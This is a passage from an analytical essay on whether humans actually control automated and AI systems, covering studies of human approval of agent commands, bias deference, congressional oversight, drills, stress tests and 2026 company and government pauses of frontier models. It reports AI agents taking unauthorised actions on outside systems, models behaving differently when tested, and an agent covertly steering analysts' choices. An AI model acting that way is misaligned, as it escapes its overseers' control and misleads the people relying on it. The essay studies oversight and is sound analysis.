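| Capacity with exercise | A committee reads the draft budget every spring and strikes out closures | The school stays open |
| Capacity without exercise | Nobody reads the draft, although parliament could overrule it | The school closes unless somebody notices in time |
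| Exercise without capacity | An official signs every closure order but cannot assess any of them | She signs the order, or saves the school only by luck |
| Neither | The system closes schools by itself, and nobody could stop it | The school closes |

Strictly speaking, nobody can exercise a capacity they lack. The official who signs closure orders performs the outward acts of control but doesn't direct anything. An audit that counted human approvals would still record every closure in the country as a person's decision.

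Many laws rely on such approvals. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the European Union's data protection law does, so even a token human role may be enough to avoid the restriction. Another 14 emphasise officials' discretion to override the algorithm. The other seven require "meaningful" human involvement, but none defines this precisely.

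Green then compared these policies with research on how people use algorithms, and concluded that the vast majority of it suggests people cannot reliably do what the policies ask. Sometimes they trust the algorithm too much. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they actually were. Other times they overrule the algorithm and make things worse. Judges in several parts of the United States often rejected recommendations to release defendants, which increased detention, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. There are exceptions, such as child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of their algorithm's errors.

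Green argues that these policies create a false sense of security and let agencies and software vendors shift the blame for mistakes onto junior staff. He proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify that use in writing, with evidence that any planned human oversight works, and win public approval. People would then make the main decision when they have time to examine the evidence.

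In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default in Claude Code for several subscription plans. In this mode, an automated check screens the AI agent's commands so that users don't have to approve each one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports a newer controlled experiment on human approval of commands, with 1,053 paid professional testers. As the programmer and blogger Simon Willison explains, each session included one clearly dangerous command in place of an ordinary permission request. People caught 13.6% of these commands, while the automated check caught 89%. According to the technology site 9to5Mac, the human figure fell to about 5% after 50 requests.

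That fall suggests that inattention was part of the problem, since testers who could not recognise a dangerous command would have done badly from the start. If so, asking people to approve every action may make them worse at catching dangerous ones. But Anthropic had an interest in this result, because it was about to replace human approval with its own product. Testers hired for a study may also have cared less about the consequences than programmers working on their own files. Anthropic still recommends that people review changes to software already in use.

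Human oversight can fail even when people pay attention and feel free to disagree. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. Some decided alone. Others had advice from either a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned participants that relying on the generic AI could lead them to discriminate.

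Participants followed both AIs about equally, and the generic one shifted their choices against women and Italians. But Gaudeul and colleagues found that participants were reluctant to take the advice of either AI. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always taking its advice. EU Policy Lab (2025), a summary of the study for the European Commission, could give the impression that participants deferred to the AI, because it says that human overseers are just as likely to follow AI advice whether or not its designers built it to be fair. Participants had the authority to override the AI, but in interviews they asked for better guidance on when to do so.

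An experiment at the University of Washington found much stronger deference. Participants picked three of five job candidates to interview, and four of the five were qualified and had equal credentials, according to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. *BiasLab* (2026), a study of bias in language models, reports that people advised by a race-biased AI chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time, while people without AI chose candidates of different races at equal rates. The researchers simulated the AI's advice to control how biased it was. Participants may have deferred more than the European professionals did because equal credentials gave them little else to base their choices on.

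These studies concern individuals judging one case at a time, so they don't show that a parliament with expert staff would do as badly. But they show that a human signature on a decision is poor evidence that a human directed it. The official who signs every closure order may close the same schools as the system that acts by itself. In the country with the official, though, citizens may think somebody is checking, and they have somebody to blame who could not have done better.

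### Four positions and their verdicts

The simplest position is that the capacity to steer is enough for control, even if it goes unused. On this view, the parliament of the hypothetical country has been in control for all twenty years. This accounts for the fact that an unused power is still a power, but it does not distinguish a parliament that directs the school map every spring from one that has forgotten the map exists.

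If only exercised capacity counts as control, parliament has not controlled what happened to the remote districts, because it never intervened and the specifications it approved did not cover them. This would explain why the closures felt like nobody's decision. But on this view, delegation that works well also counts as a lack of control, and officials have control whenever they sign something. Defenders of the view could add that only effective interventions count, but people cannot intervene effectively without capacity.

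A third position requires standby control with actual monitoring. People must have a course in mind, watch for departures from it and be ready to act. Parliament fails this test for the remote districts, but it might pass for blackouts if it would respond to one at once. People can pass the test even if the manager they watch never needs correcting. But people who watch one approval request after another may soon stop paying attention, and then they are no longer really monitoring. They also have to monitor the right decisions. A committee that watched only the budget system would see schools closing but might miss the credit and electricity decisions that drive families away.

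Finally, capacity may be necessary for control but not sufficient. The arguments above suggest that people also need a working link between what they want and what happens. People might provide that link by intervening or monitoring, or the operators might provide it by adjusting the system to what they expect people to do. In the country as described, parliament has the capacity but no such link, so it does not control what happens to the remote districts.

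The positions differ more clearly when we vary the country:

| Version of the country | Capacity alone | Exercise alone | Standby control with monitoring | Capacity and a working link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament could act, but nobody watches | In control | Not in control | Not in control | Not in control |
| Nobody watches, and the staff who could replace the system have gone | Not in control | Not in control | Not in control | Not in control |
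| A committee reads every draft and has never needed to act | In control | Not in control | In control | In control |
| Officials sign budgets they cannot assess | Not in control | In control, if signatures count | Not in control | Not in control |
| Nobody watches, but the supplier keeps schools open, as voters want, because it fears a parliament that could act | In control | Not in control | Not in control | In control |

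Requiring both capacity and a working link fits the arguments best. Under this requirement, successful delegation counts as control and empty signatures do not. It is also consistent with Friedrich's point that a power can work through fear. The frightened supplier is the hardest case for it, because parliament's control would end if the supplier stopped being afraid, and members who were not watching might not find out for years.

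This position leads to the same verdict on the first two versions of the country, although they need different remedies. Anyone who concludes that humans are "not in control" should therefore specify what is missing. In the country as described, only parliament's attention is missing, and a committee that tracked each district's population could start providing it within a year. If the budget staff have gone, the same committee could only watch the districts empty until the ministry had trained replacements.

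## Judging a capacity without using it

A committee that starts watching the remote districts can save their schools only if the education ministry still has people who can draw up a school budget. Parliament could test this by suspending the budget system, but if those people had left, the country would have no school budget. The easiest evidence to get without suspending the system is the record of parliament's inaction, and political scientists have argued for decades about what such a record shows.

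### Why Congress rarely intervened

The United States Congress creates and funds federal agencies, but for a long time it seemed to take little interest in what they did. Weingast and Moran, in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy*, list the usual evidence: Congress held few oversight hearings and gave only cursory attention to appointments and budgets, and many members knew little about how the agencies worked. Many scholars concluded that the agencies largely ran themselves.

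In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) distinguished "police patrol" from "fire alarm" oversight of agencies. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2020) summarise the difference. In a police patrol, members of Congress look for trouble themselves by reading documents, commissioning studies, observing agencies in the field and holding hearings, all of which takes time and money. A fire alarm is a set of rules that lets citizens and interest groups monitor an agency for Congress. Members can then wait until somebody complains, so a Congress that relies on alarms will look idle whenever nothing is wrong.

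A capacity will also look idle when nothing alerts people to the problems that call for its use. In the hypothetical country, parents can complain when a school closes, but a shopkeeper who cannot get a loan has no way of knowing that the same thing is happening in forty other towns.

Weingast and Moran thought Congress could control agencies even without complaints. Its committees influence appointments long before the confirmation hearing and reward cooperative agencies with money, while their staff keep in informal contact with officials. Hearings and investigations are a "club behind the door" for agencies that get out of hand, and the more effective they are as a threat, the less often Congress has to use them. This is the rule of anticipated reactions applied to a legislature. Weingast and Moran concluded that rare hearings are consistent with both agency independence and congressional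 control, so scholars need other evidence to decide between the two theories.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had a reputation in the 1970s as a runaway agency. In 1979 senators publicly rebuked it, and over the next two years Congress halted its most controversial investigations and its attempt to restrict advertising aimed at children. But most of the rules that drew criticism had originated in Congress or at its urging, and as late as 1977 Congress was scolding the FTC for being too slow. This counts against the usual story, that Congress had finally noticed what the FTC was doing.

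The Senate subcommittee that oversaw the FTC had changed. Only two of its six members in 1977 had served the year before. Weingast and Moran measured senators' views with ratings from Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal lobbying group. These ratings correctly predicted 82% of individual senators' votes on FTC matters. Between 1977 and 1979, the subcommittee's average rating fell from 57 to 26, while the whole Senate's fell only from 46 to 38. In data for 1964 to 1976, the FTC brought a larger share of its cases under new consumer laws when the subcommittee's ratings were high, and a smaller share under an older law that protected small businesses. Weingast and Moran's *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?* (1983) presents the full analysis as a test between the two theories.

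The method is useful because an observer can check, without waiting for an intervention, whether outcomes change when the supposed controllers want something different. But it can mislead. The public mood that elected consumer-minded senators may also have influenced the FTC directly, and presidents, who nominate its commissioners, respond to the same mood.

The political scientist Terry Moe attacked this research in 1987. According to adambrown.info's *Moe*, a set of notes on his article, he objected that other institutions influence agencies too, and that the theory shows how Congress might control them without showing that anyone should expect it to. A further problem is that a Congress that had abdicated would also hold few hearings, and nobody can see whether Congress could punish an agency if it never tries. Whatever one thinks of the statistics, Congress did stop the FTC in 1979, which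 shows that it could, but this is weaker evidence about the agencies it left alone.

Scholars have long disagreed about whether legislators control the officials they delegate to. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, describe one camp that expects expert officials to mislead legislators, and so equates delegation with abdication, and another that points to how much oversight legislators carry out. The disagreement persists partly because it is hard to decide what counts as oversight. Selin (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, finds that Congress oversees the executive much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had considered. Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, argues that oversight significantly affects what agencies do, even though Congress is poorly designed to provide it. Brookings' *A Congressional Oversight Office* warns that a polarised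 Congress has largely given up routine patrols and may lose its power to the executive. These findings are compatible, since a legislature can send many letters and still not look for problems before they occur. But before reporting that a parliament has been silent for twenty years, an observer should check whether its staff were in regular informal contact with officials during that time.

### What twenty silent years are worth

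If the silence is real, an observer can use Bayes' rule to work out how much can be learned from it. The rule updates the probability of a hypothesis based on how likely the evidence would be under each hypothesis.

Say the observer starts out thinking it equally likely that parliament has the capacity to suspend an AI system and that it lacks it. A capable parliament would have a 5% chance of suspending one in any given year, and an incapable parliament would never succeed. The chance that a capable parliament does nothing for twenty years is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. For an incapable parliament it is 100%. So

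P(capacity, given silence) = (0.5 × 0.36) / (0.5 × 0.36 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.26

Twenty silent years have lowered the probability of capacity from 50% to about 26%.

The 5% combines the chance that an occasion for intervening arises with the chance that a capable parliament would take it. If no occasion arose, even a capable parliament would have stayed silent, so the probability that parliament is capable remains 50% however many years pass. Counting occasions is therefore better than counting years.

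| What the observer knows about the twenty years | Chance that a capable parliament would have stayed silent | Probability of capacity, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| No occasion arose | 100% | 50% |
| A capable parliament had a 1% chance of acting each year | 82% | 45% |
| A capable parliament had a 5% chance of acting each year | 36% | 26% |
| Three clear occasions arose, and a capable parliament would have acted on each with a probability of one half | 12.5% | 11% |

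The emptying of the remote districts surely gave parliament reason to act, but a capable parliament that was not watching would have missed it. To allow for this, the observer can start with three hypotheses, each with a probability of one third: parliament is capable and attentive, capable but inattentive, or incapable. Only a capable and attentive parliament would have acted, again with a chance of 5% a year. After twenty years of silence, the probability of that hypothesis falls from 33% to 15%, and the other two rise to 42% each. The probability that parliament is capable falls only from 67% to 58%. The observer learns more about attention than about capacity, and another hundred years of silence would not help to distinguish a capable but inattentive parliament from an incapable one.

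Since an incapable parliament is always silent, silence can make capacity more likely only when combined with what the other side did. Suppose a supplier facing a capable parliament would have a 90% chance of keeping rural schools open, for fear of a suspension, and a supplier with nothing to fear would have a 30% chance. If the schools have stayed open and parliament has never acted, the probability that parliament is capable rises from 50% to 75%. This is why the study of the FTC looked at the agency's cases as well as the hearings.

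Nobody has measured any of these probabilities for a real parliament, and a different starting point would give different answers. But the calculation does show what evidence to look for: past occasions, signs of attention, and what the system's operators did when they might have expected trouble.

### Approving, interrupting and catching mistakes

People who supervise AI coding agents make many small decisions and leave a record of them. As described earlier, experienced Claude Code users turn approval off more often than new users but also interrupt more often, so either figure alone would be misleading.

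In the same study by Anthropic, 87% of the software tool uses by agents on its public service had some form of human involvement when the task was among the simplest, compared with 67% when it was highly complex. Claude Code also asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on the most complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. Such questions can alert people that they need to step in, provided the agent recognises that it is unsure. But Claude itself classified the data, and some oversight may have gone unrecorded because Anthropic could not see checks that customers made after an agent had finished.

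In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of the permission requests they see. We can't tell from this rate alone whether users review the requests carefully. People who read every request would approve nearly all of them because most commands are harmless, and people who click without reading would too.

The experiment with planted commands, described earlier, avoided this problem by showing testers commands that any attentive programmer should have refused. Even early in a session, the paid testers refused only about 17% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic's automated check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and the testers blocked only six that the check had let through.

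Users reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presents for approval. These were real users, whereas paid testers approved the planted commands, so the two groups may differ. But the contrast suggests that people can still say no when a question seems worth their time, and the 97% is not enough to conclude that they have lost the ability. In separate research, Anthropic found that sessions succeed more often when the user knows the subject well, although experts do only modestly better than intermediate users.

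People can also make every decision themselves and still not be steering. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian news report, describes an experiment with analysts experienced in working out cause and effect from data. Fifty of them used Claude Code to assess a fictional advice programme for farms, which required four decisions about method. For each decision, the researchers secretly picked one of two reasonable options at random and had the agent argue for it. The analysts chose that option 86% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the agent had no influence. Analysts who had already stated a preference switched in 60% of cases when the agent argued for the other option, and in 6% when it agreed with them.

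This experiment tested whether outcomes followed the AI's recommendation, whereas Weingast and Moran's FTC study tested whether they followed the overseers' wishes. Because the researchers assigned the recommendations at random, public mood or another shared cause can't explain the match. The analysts were poor judges of what had happened, since 52% of those who answered a questionnaire thought their final recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's. Still, either option was defensible, so they gave up little by following the agent. The agent also had less influence on the conclusion. When it favoured expanding the programme to all farms, 54% of analysts recommended that, compared with 36% when it favoured another approach.

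A government could use both methods. It could plant a few indefensible school closures in the draft budget to see whether the committee strikes them out. It could also have the budget system pick at random which of two equally good options to recommend, to see whether the committee's choices follow the recommendations.

### Five steps that all have to work

Planted errors test whether people notice mistakes. To redirect a system, members of parliament also have to agree on what to do and give a valid order, officials have to carry it out, and the country has to cope with what follows. An observer can test each of these steps separately without suspending the system.

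| Step | A way to test it |
|---|---|
| Noticing | Plant faulty closures in the draft budget and see who finds them |
| Agreeing | Hold a secret vote on the conditions under which members would support a suspension |
| Ordering | Draft the order and have the supplier confirm in writing what it would do on receiving it |
| Executing | Have ministry staff draw up a school budget without the system, alongside the real one |
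| Coping afterwards | Work out whether schools could run on the substitute budget for a term |

A capacity may be unreliable even if the result for each step looks reassuring. If each of five steps works 95% of the time and they fail independently, all five will work about 77% of the time (0.95⁵), so the capacity would fail almost one time in four.

Independence is a strong assumption, because one event can stop several steps from working. A power cut might disable the ministry's computers, the telephones that members use to call a vote and the payment system that schools depend on. When every step in a chain has to work, shared causes make the whole chain work more often on average. If every step fails 5% of the time but the failures always coincide, the whole chain works 95% of the time. But the failures then happen in the same few emergencies, which may be the ones that matter.

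Suppose each step works 99% of the time on nine occasions out of ten, but only 59% of the time on the tenth, when the power is out. Each step still works 95% of the time on average. The whole chain works on about 86% of occasions, which is better than the 77% expected if the steps failed independently, but during a power cut it works only about 7% of the time. An auditor who tested every step on quiet days would find that each almost always worked, and would miss that the parliament could rarely act during a power cut.

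Backups give less protection when they can fail for the same reason. Two reserve control rooms that each fail 5% of the time would both fail in one emergency in 400 if their failures were independent. If they fail only when a telephone line they share fails, they fail together in one emergency in 20. It therefore helps to check what the steps and their backups have in common before multiplying any percentages. In a country that runs on a few AI systems, they may all depend on the system that parliament wants to suspend.

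### How many drills are enough

A drill tests several steps together. Suppose the ministry practises taking over the school budget ten times and succeeds every time. A ministry that fails 26% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of ten successes in a row, since 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. So at 95% confidence, ten successful drills rule out only failure rates above 26%.

Lowering that limit to about 5% takes sixty drills without a failure. Dividing three by the number of failure-free drills gives roughly the limit once there are more than about twenty. At one drill a year, the staff who passed the first would have retired long before the sixtieth. The calculation also assumes that every drill is equally difficult and resembles a real takeover.

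Even so, an observer can learn more from a few drills than from decades in which the capacity goes unused. The observer in the earlier example thought after twenty quiet years that there was a 26% chance that parliament was capable. If a capable parliament would pass a realistic drill 90% of the time and an incapable one 20% of the time, a single pass raises that probability to about 62%. A failed drill is also useful, because it usually shows which step went wrong while there is still time to fix it.

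### Certifying weapons that nobody explodes

Some capacities are too dangerous to try out even once. The United States stopped its explosive tests of nuclear weapons in September 1992, after more than 1,000 tests, and has since relied on evidence about the parts to judge whether ageing warheads would work. Technicians take a sample of warheads apart every year and look for signs of ageing. Physicists use chemical explosives to compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction, and they check computer simulations against measurements from the old explosions. Each year the heads of the three weapons laboratories report whether they have confidence in the weapons and whether they need an explosive test to be sure. The law also requires them to have teams of experts challenge these assessments.

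To combine the evidence, the laboratories compare a margin with an uncertainty. In a thermonuclear weapon, a first stage has to release enough energy to set off the second. The margin, *M*, is the amount by which scientists expect it to exceed the minimum. The uncertainty, *U*, is how far wrong they might be about the expected energy and the minimum together. They then look at the ratio:

confidence ratio = *M* / *U*

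If the first stage should release 10 units of energy and the second needs 7, the margin is 3. If the uncertainty is 1.5, the ratio of margin to uncertainty is 2, and the weapon should work even if the estimates are wrong by as much as the scientists think possible. If the ratio were below 1, an error that large could make the weapon fail.

The same arithmetic would work for parts of the hypothetical country. Suppose hospitals have enough fuel to run their generators for 12 hours, and operators expect to need 8 hours to take over the electricity grid by hand. The margin is 4 hours. If recent drills suggest that the estimate could be wrong by 2 hours, the ratio of the margin to the uncertainty is 2. If nobody has held a drill for a decade and the estimate could be wrong by 8 hours, the ratio is 0.5, even though the best estimate is still 8 hours. The government could restore the ratio to 2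 by holding drills until the uncertainty was back to 2 hours, or by storing enough fuel for 24 hours.

Unlike observers of parliaments, weapons scientists have an archive of real explosions and a physical theory that connects the state of the parts to what the whole will do. No comparable theory predicts whether frightened members will vote for a suspension. Even for warheads, *U* includes only the doubts somebody has thought of. The method works best for the later steps, executing and coping, where an engineer can name a threshold and measure how far away it is.

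### Banks in the spring of 2023

Bank regulators have a harder job than weapons scientists because a bank's survival depends on how people behave. In a stress test, a regulator estimates whether a bank would still have enough capital after its losses in a hypothetical severe recession. A resolution plan sets out how the authorities could wind up a failing bank without a public rescue. Both became common after the 2008 financial crisis, and both concern abilities that everyone hopes never to need.

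Silicon Valley Bank, which had more than $200 billion in assets, failed on 10 March 2023. It had invested heavily in long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose. After it announced a loss, customers withdrew more than $40 billion in one day. The Federal Reserve had never put the bank through its supervisory stress test, because the bank had grown quickly and the rules would not have required one until 2024. An earlier test might not have helped, because the severe scenario for 2022 combined a deep recession with low interest rates, not the rising rates that hurt the bank.

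The bank did run tests of its own. The Federal Reserve's review of the failure, published that April, found that when a model showed the bank taking more interest-rate risk than its limits allowed, managers changed the model's assumptions about how long customers would leave their money in the bank. This brought the result back within the limits without reducing the risk. The review also found that in 2022 the bank did not test its ability to borrow from the Federal Reserve's emergency lending facility, which is open to any bank of its kind with suitable collateral, and that it lacked the arrangements it needed to borrow there. The bank therefore had a source of emergency cash on paper but was not ready to use it on the day it needed to.

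On 15 March 2023, the Swiss authorities announced that Credit Suisse met the capital and liquidity requirements for banks of its importance. Four days later, with customers still withdrawing money, they arranged for UBS to buy it with help from the state. They had spent years preparing a resolution plan but didn't use it. The finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, said that following the plan would probably have set off an international financial crisis. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries, later reviewed the episode and concluded that the plan could have been carried out instead.

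Both may be right. Officials may have been able to carry out every instruction in the plan, and the government may have had good reason to fear what would happen next. Of the five steps, the plan covered ordering and executing. The doubts were about coping afterwards, and they stopped the authorities from agreeing to use the plan. American officials also departed from their usual procedure that month by guaranteeing even the deposits at Silicon Valley Bank that exceeded the insurance limit. A government that has a plan for switching off an AI system may likewise find, when it has to decide, that it would accept almost any other arrangement.

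The tests can still be useful despite these failures. Stress tests lead banks to hold more capital, and a bank that survives for that reason never appears in a list of failures. But the failures show three ways a reassuring result can mislead: the test may use the wrong scenario, the institution may adjust the test, or nobody may be willing to carry out a plan that works.

### Where tests go wrong

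Members of parliament who take part in a drill know they can vote for a suspension without risking a blackout or their seats, so their votes are weak evidence of whether they would approve a real suspension. Organisers also usually announce the date in advance and rarely simulate two failures at once.

A test is more realistic if it uses the capacity for real on a small scale. Netflix wrote a program that randomly switches off the company's servers during working hours, so that engineers find weaknesses while they are at their desks. Parliament could suspend the budget system in one district for a term. If the schools there stayed open and the teachers were paid, that would be better evidence than a rehearsal. It still wouldn't show whether the ministry could manage the whole country, because a single district can be run with staff borrowed from all the others.

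Live tests can cause the damage they are meant to prevent. On 26 April 1986, operators at the Chernobyl nuclear power station were testing whether a slowing turbine could briefly power the cooling pumps after a loss of electricity. Mistakes in preparing and running the test, together with design flaws, led to the explosion that destroyed the reactor. A test can also use up what it measures, as when technicians take apart a warhead and cannot rebuild it. Testing a finkish capacity could also remove it. For example, the parliament's supplier may withdraw the manual-control software once somebody proposes a suspension, so a drill that too closely resembled a proposal could trigger the withdrawal.

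More often, a drill improves the capacity, because people learn from it. This is good for the country, but the observer learns how well the staff perform just after practising and less about how they would perform five years later. Similarly, if an audit prompts a ministry to train for a month beforehand, it measures the effect of that training rather than the ministry's usual capacity.

Whoever is being tested may also behave differently because of the test. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution during them. On the road, the same cars emitted far more than the legal limit. AI systems may do something similar without being programmed to, and Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. People change their behaviour too. The testers who approved dangerous commands knew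 they were in a study, though not what it was about, and might have been even less careful if they had thought nobody was watching.

In the hypothetical country, the supplier of the budget system has a strong incentive to perform well in an announced drill. It might hand over the enrolment records within an hour during the drill, but take three weeks when a suspension would end its contract. The ministry would learn more by asking for the records on an ordinary day, without saying why it wants them.

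## Powers over AI that have been used and powers that have not

Between June and October 2026, two AI companies and one government stopped or restricted some of the world's most advanced AI systems. These actions are better evidence of the capacity to control AI than drills or years in which a power goes unused, because somebody gave a real order and others carried it out. How much each action shows about human control depends on who gave the order and what it covered.

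### Companies that stopped their own work

The companies acted after AI agents repeatedly took unauthorised actions on outside computer systems, mostly during testing or training.

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then imposed a two-week pause on reinforcement learning (a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) for the latest models it intended to release. It delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. OpenAI did not quantify the cost but reported "great cost and delays" to its research. Its new monitoring needs about 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors.

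On 7 August OpenAI said that an upcoming model, Astra, might be capable of critical-level cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its own Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published 25 days later, confirmed that Astra had reached the critical level and announced that the company would release it soon, with its most advanced cyber functions limited at first to a group of testers. OpenAI set the threshold, judged that Astra had crossed it, and decided that the protections were good enough.

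A second pause followed in September. OpenAI said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). Training resumed on 1 October. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes OpenAI as saying the pause lasted 11 days, so it began around 20 September, several days before the public heard of it.

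The public also learned of the restart late. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) dates the announcement to 23 October, three weeks after training had resumed. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, two outside safety evaluators, had reported weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

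In late September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This went further than a pause, although OpenAI could still change its mind.

Anthropic also halted some of its own work. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and briefly its own tests, after the summer's incidents. For several weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on its higher-risk environments (sets of tasks). Most of this training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments were still waiting for a manual review or a better automated check.

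In April, before those incidents came to light, Anthropic froze all changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work.

The two companies could therefore notice a problem, agree on a response, give the order, carry it out and cope with the delay. OpenAI has also turned part of this capacity into standby control. Its monitoring system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If the alert suggests a breach of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. Anthropic found that some of its reviewers had wrongly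 dismissed alerts as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. A rule like OpenAI's would not prevent that mistake, because it depends on staff judging correctly which alarms are false.

### Governments that cut off access

Anthropic released two closely related models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Three days later, at 5:21pm Eastern time, it received a US government order to suspend all access to them by foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the order as an export control directive, a measure that restricts foreigners' access to sensitive technology. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Willison (2026) was sending Fable 5 a message about once a minute that evening and lost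 access at 9:59pm, less than five hours after the order arrived.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. It had imposed them after a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a new automated check blocks that method in more than 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on releasing future models and to report malicious activity, according to Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*.

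Anthropic said that the order was a mistake, that weaker models could find the same software flaws, and that the letter had given no specific reason. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but even if it was right, the government had shown that it could withdraw a leading AI model in an evening.

Anyone who looked only at laws about AI would have missed this power, because the government used a tool designed for exports. The tool was blunt. The order was aimed at foreigners but also cut off Americans, and it left Anthropic's other models on sale. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, writes that the episode underscored the lack of a consistent regulatory framework for AI. Anthropic says it wants governments to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

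The order may have made other companies more cooperative. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a few government-approved partners, and in August OpenAI voluntarily told officials that it would delay Astra. The delay looks like an anticipated reaction, but OpenAI's own framework already required it to slow Astra down.

Italy had used a similar power three years earlier. On 30 March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and the company blocked ChatGPT there the next day. It restored the service on 28 April after adding privacy information, a way for people to object to the use of their data in training, and an age check. A national regulator obtained these changes from a foreign company in four weeks, although ChatGPT stayed available elsewhere.

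### Europe's largely unused powers

Unlike the United States in June, the European Union has powers designed for AI models. The AI Act's rules for providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task, took effect in 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand technical documents, evaluate models, order corrective steps and fine providers (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

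The Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall AI models "in extreme cases", a spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said on 11 September. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers it new for the Commission to publicly raise the possibility of a recall in connection with specific incidents.

So far, the Commission appears to have used only the mildest of these powers. On 29 August it sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered safety and security, and its recipients reportedly included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training material. If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate a model itself. There is no public record of a fine,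 restriction or recall under these powers.

Staffing is a better indication than a few months of restraint of whether the Commission could go further. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people just before enforcement began. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the AI Office was adding another 38. The engineers whom Anthropic moved to security, reliability and privacy work in April outnumbered the original unit four to one. A small team can ask a company for documents, but it may struggle to check the answers when several companies are releasing models at once.

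The Commission may also hesitate for political reasons. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that researchers and civic groups urged it to use its powers early, while an official promised a "constructive dialogue" with companies. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump warned that Europe would pay "a very big price". A similar fine on an AI company could lead to a trade dispute, but the Google fine suggests the Commission is willing to penalise large American companies.

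The powers might influence companies even if the Commission never uses them in full. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed a voluntary code that helps them show they comply with the Act. They may have feared enforcement, or found it convenient to have a standard way to comply. Meta refused to sign despite the prospect of fines, and X signed only the chapter on safety and security.

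Even a recall would apply only to the European market, so the developer could keep training the model and selling it elsewhere. The Commission also cannot guarantee Europeans access to a model. They lost access to Fable 5 in June because of a decision made in Washington.

### One company's pause and the speed of the field

Each of the orders that took effect left most AI development free to continue:

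| Order | Who could start and end it | What stopped | What could continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first pause, 2026 | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest run until 28 August | Smaller runs while the largest was on hold, and other companies' work |
| OpenAI's second pause, 2026 | OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most advanced models, for 11 days | Other companies' work |
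| Anthropic's pauses, summer 2026 | Anthropic | Some cybersecurity tests, and higher-risk training for several weeks | Lower-risk training, and other companies' work |
| US directive, June 2026 | The US government | Access to two models for nearly three weeks | Access to Anthropic's other models, and training |
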